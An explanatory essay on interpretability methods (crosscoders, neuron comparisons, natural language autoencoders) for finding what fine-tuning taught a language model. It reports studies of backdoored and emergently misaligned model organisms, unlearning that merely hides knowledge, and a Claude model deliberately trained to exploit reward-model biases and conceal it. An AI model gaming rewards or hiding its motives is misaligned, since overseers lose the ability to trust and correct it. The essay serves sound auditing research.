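A good control for a claim that fine-tuning taught a model about harm would be a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned on data from which it can't learn about harm. The data should have the same chat template, about the same length and the same share of refusals, but with the refusals attached to harmless requests chosen at random. The number of training steps, the learning rate and, ideally, the overall change in activations should also match. The control model will probably acquire latents for the template and the wording of refusals, but nothing in the fine-tuning data would lead it to acquire one for harm.

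Let $N_{\text{tuned}}(\tau)$ be the number of latents that score above some cut-off $\tau$ for exclusivity in the real comparison, and $N_{\text{control}}(\tau)$ the number in the control comparison. The share of false discoveries is then roughly

$$\frac{N_{\text{control}}(\tau)}{N_{\text{tuned}}(\tau)}$$

If 40 latents have a relative decoder norm above 0.9 in the real comparison and 30 do in the control, about three quarters of the 40 probably have nothing to do with harm. If Latent Scaling reduces the counts to 12 and 1, the estimate falls to about 8% of the 12. The control needs several training runs, because the count will vary between seeds. Alternatively, one crosscoder with three decoders could cover the base, control and tuned models, which would avoid having to match latents between dictionaries. A latent for harm should then have a long decoder vector only for the tuned model.

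The frozen dictionaries could serve as another control. Korznikov and colleagues note that their method would also work for crosscoders, though they have not tried it. A researcher could freeze a crosscoder's encoder at random values, train the rest, and see which passages activate the latents with the highest relative norms. If these are the same harmful requests found with the fully trained crosscoder, the difference between the models is probably real, since it doesn't depend on a well-trained dictionary. But in that case, finding those requests with the trained crosscoder would not be evidence that its harm latent matches a feature of the model.

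## Comparing models without a learned dictionary

If a crosscoder with a random encoder can find the same harmful requests as a fully trained one, a researcher may not need a trained dictionary. The activation difference lens identifies the subject of narrow fine-tuning from averages alone, and Delta-Crosscoder did only about as well. But an average over unrelated texts shows little about how rewording a request changes its representation. Studying that requires something to measure on each request, and researchers can use the model's own neurons or ordinary-language descriptions of its activations instead of latents.

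### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In most current models, neuron $j$ of an MLP reads the MLP's input $x$ along two directions and multiplies the results:

$$a_j(x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is close to zero when $g_j\cdot x$ is very negative. The neuron then adds $a_j(x)\,w_j$ to the residual stream. Its output vector $w_j$ is the same for every token, like a latent's decoder vector. Unlike a latent, a neuron can have a negative value, in which case it adds a positive multiple of $-w_j$.

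Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give three reasons researchers turned away from neurons. A single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Early measurements were also discouraging. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

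### Small circuits made of neurons

SAEs also seemed to give much simpler explanations of how a model does a task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this advantage came largely from the way researchers had made the comparison. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much each neuron or latent affects the choice of verb, kept the most important ones, and replaced all the others with their average values. If $m$ is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, the share of the ability that the kept set $C$ preserves is

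$$\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing}$$

where $m_\varnothing$ is the result when averages replace everything.

Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as its neurons. Each entry is a sum over all the MLP's neurons, so one neuron's contribution is spread across thousands of entries. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the ability, and SAE latents no longer gave smaller circuits than neurons did.

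Verb agreement is a simple task, and even a small circuit could consist of neurons that nobody can interpret. The researchers also studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Using neurons to compare models also avoids reconstruction error and doesn't depend on a dictionary's size or random seed.

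### One output, several inputs

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have a single effect. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate it did not mention the name.

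Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, which translates a direction in a middle layer into words. The J-lens averages Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

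The "John" neuron also shows that a clean output doesn't prove a neuron represents a concept. The apostle and the password cracker share only a name, so the neuron represents a word the model is about to write. A neuron that adds "sorry" after refusal training could have an equally clean output without tracking harm.

### The challenge to superposition

Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread it. In an early image model, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Researchers concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. Architectural improvements alone made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of a similar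 model easy to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its original job to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treated the positive and negative values of each neuron separately, about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

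The "do it yourself" neuron shows why a neuron with a single function can still be hard to classify. It first detected a surface cue, then came to respond to the phrase that the cue abbreviates. If it still fires on the letters, it isn't a concept feature by the usual tests, even though the shift from abbreviation to phrase makes sense. Similarly, a neuron for "bomb" could start firing on other dangerous requests during fine-tuning and still fire on harmless uses of the word.

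Clean neurons also wouldn't remove superposition from the residual stream. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but a residual-stream activation has only 4,096 entries, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles. Cammarata's argument is therefore stronger against training dictionaries on neurons than against training SAEs on the residual stream. Most of the comparisons of base and tuned models have used residual-stream SAEs. In *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) says Cammarata's essay found that SAEs mostly recovered copies of existing neurons, and calls its conclusion a working hypothesis.

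*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron values to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, although some had mixed roles. A language model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

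However, random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates a neuron. A description that is too broad, such as "harmful requests" for a neuron that responds only to "bomb", could therefore still pass these tests, as it could with the interpretability scores for latents. The tests support the claim that people can describe neurons, but they don't show whether a neuron responds to a concept or a surface cue.

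The main objection so far concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted into experts. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead. That check didn't include Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself. Goodfire does not appear to have replied.

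A larger model may represent more about each token, so the rising count doesn't refute the claim that each neuron has one main job. inneratom-ai plans to test that claim by labelling neurons. But nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, so comparing two models requires a way to choose which neurons to read.

### Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron in the tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model. No dictionary is needed to match them. When both models read the same text, the change in a neuron's contribution splits exactly into two parts:

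$$a_j^T w_j^T-a_j^B w_j^B=(a_j^T-a_j^B)\,w_j^B+a_j^T\,(w_j^T-w_j^B)$$

The first part is the old output vector scaled by the change in activation, and the second comes from the change in the output vector itself. Suppose a neuron that adds a warning fires at 0.2 on requests for poison before fine-tuning and at 1.0 afterwards, with the same output vector. The whole change is then $0.8\,w_j^B$, so the model is using an old function in a new context. The neuron's input weights may not have changed, since fine-tuning could instead have altered the input it receives from earlier layers.

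Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its base version. Their model organisms had backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits from subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, such as number sequences. They looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and used the comparison to build auditing methods that work from the weights. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons gained in pretraining, and that the neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

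This result agrees with the evidence from the toxic persona latent and the backtracking direction, and it avoids one problem with SAE evidence for reuse, which is having to decide whether two latents from different dictionaries match. But all three kinds of model organism could plausibly get their behaviour from representations the base model already had. Emergent misalignment seems to draw on an existing persona, and a model that learns a liking for cats from number sequences presumably knew about cats beforehand. The result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning on a subject the base model barely knew.

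The reuse of neurons after fine-tuning is also partly a result of choosing the neuron as the unit of comparison. Fine-tuning normally adds no neurons, so anything it teaches must come from changes to existing ones, and many small changes can add up to a new direction. Suppose 1,000 active neurons each fire at strength 1 and have output vectors of length 1. Fine-tuning shifts each vector by 0.001 along a new direction $n$, at right angles to all of them. Each vector keeps a cosine of 0.9999995 with its old direction, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss the change. But together the neurons now add $n$ at strength 1. Low-rank fine-tuning could easily have this effect, because a rank-one correction to an MLP's output weights moves every neuron's output vector along the same line. Researchers should therefore also look for a direction that the shifts share.

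Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, without training anything on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Beating a keyword search suggests that these neurons respond to more than a short list of words, but it does not show how they respond to a harmless sentence containing a word associated with harm, such as "bomb" in "bath bomb". The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained steering methods.

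They also used neurons to study unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge, in this case of hacking techniques covered by the WMDP-cyber benchmark. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The unlearning that generalised best appeared to work like a backdoor, with certain inputs switching the suppression on. A fall in benchmark scores is therefore as ambiguous as a rise in refusals, because a model may still have a concept it no longer answers questions about.

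### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of latents with a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

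$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-R(V(x))\rVert_2^2$$

The researchers first fine-tune both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. This raises explained variance from 0.3–0.4 after fine-tuning to 0.6–0.8. As with an SAE, the objective is reconstruction, which doesn't require a description to be true. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered explained variance only slightly, so they probably don't rely on a private code between the two copies.

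One investigation came close to showing what fine-tuning had taught a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt reached the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word was not responsible. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's native language from slight and unreliable hints.

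### The auditing test

The main test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

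According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions but without access to the model's training data. It won under 3% of the time without the descriptions, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not help reliably in any condition. They had latents for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected the habits.

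The comparison favours the descriptions in one way. The researchers trained both tools on general text that did not include the invented study, but the verbalizer, unlike the SAE, began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had read about the study. In earlier work that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, auditors succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the documents. When an agent could search the pretraining documents, it found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions gave no benefit.

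Starting the verbalizer as a copy of the tuned model also makes it harder to compare models. If its description of an activation from a recipe mentions reward models, the idea may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Verbalizers trained on a later layer started with the same knowledge, but their descriptions often mentioned specific biases and not reward models. Initial knowledge alone can't explain that difference, which is some evidence that the idea came from the activation. A more direct control would give the same verbalizer the base model's activations on the same recipe. If the description still mentioned reward-model bias, it would not be evidence that fine-tuning had put the idea into the activations. This control looks feasible because descriptions seem to transfer between versions of a model, though the researchers have not studied transfer carefully.

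### When a fluent description is wrong

Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations. Claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

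These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text, but there is no similar reference for checking a claim that the model considers a request harmful. A theme can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Because a verbalizer is a capable language model, it might infer "a dangerous request" from an activation that encodes little more than the word "bomb". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this kind of extra inference the most worrying possibility. A latent's description can also be misleading, but the latent's value comes from a simple calculation that a researcher can inspect.

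Editing a description gives a causal test. The researchers had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose next line would normally end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time. However, the edit contained the word "mouse", so it might only have made that word more likely.

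Another experiment avoids this problem. The model was asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even answers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common, and worked better than a random direction. The edit didn't name an odd number, so it probably changed something the model used to choose its answer. However, the model's original tendency to give even answers was fragile and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

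### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of the reasons are that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a less complete record, and that there is a growing need to find out why models have misbehaved. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors in use at Anthropic, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*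 (2025).

These decisions reflect what the teams expect to be useful soon, and they aren't evidence that SAE latents are wrong. The new programme still includes finding out what fine-tuning taught a model, since fine-tuning often causes unwanted behaviour. A team that needs to find the cause quickly can act on a description that leads to faulty training data, as happened with the Russian answers, without first working out which directions are new.

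### Choosing a tool

Neither neurons nor descriptions capture all the directions the base model already had, so neither alone is enough to tell whether fine-tuning added a new one.

| Tool | Was it new? | Concept or cue? | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE or crosscoder | Lists candidates, some of them false because of shrinkage, decoupling or rotation | Measure a latent on paraphrases and isolated cues | Steer with the latent or ablate it, though the model may also use what the dictionary misses |
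| Neurons | No matching needed, but small changes to many neurons can hide a new direction | Measure a neuron in the same way; it may respond to both | Switch neurons off, or restore their base weights in the tuned model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Compare descriptions of both models, allowing for what the verbalizer knows | Compare descriptions of paraphrases and isolated cues | Edit a description and steer with the difference |
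| Activation difference lens | Finds the subject, which the base model may already represent | Little help, because it mostly reads a constant offset | Steer with the average difference |

Latents and neurons give a number for each token. To measure descriptions, a researcher would have to sample many of them and count how often they mention harm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model for this kind of grading in their work on whether models recognise tests, and it agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 descriptions.

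Suppose 18 of 20 descriptions mention harm for a request to build a bomb, 17 of 20 for a paraphrase without any weapons vocabulary, and 2 of 20 for a question about bath bombs. That would be good evidence that the activations encode more than the word "bomb", provided the verbalizer isn't inferring the danger itself. If the base model's activations gave similar counts, fine-tuning would most likely have linked refusal to a concept the model already had.
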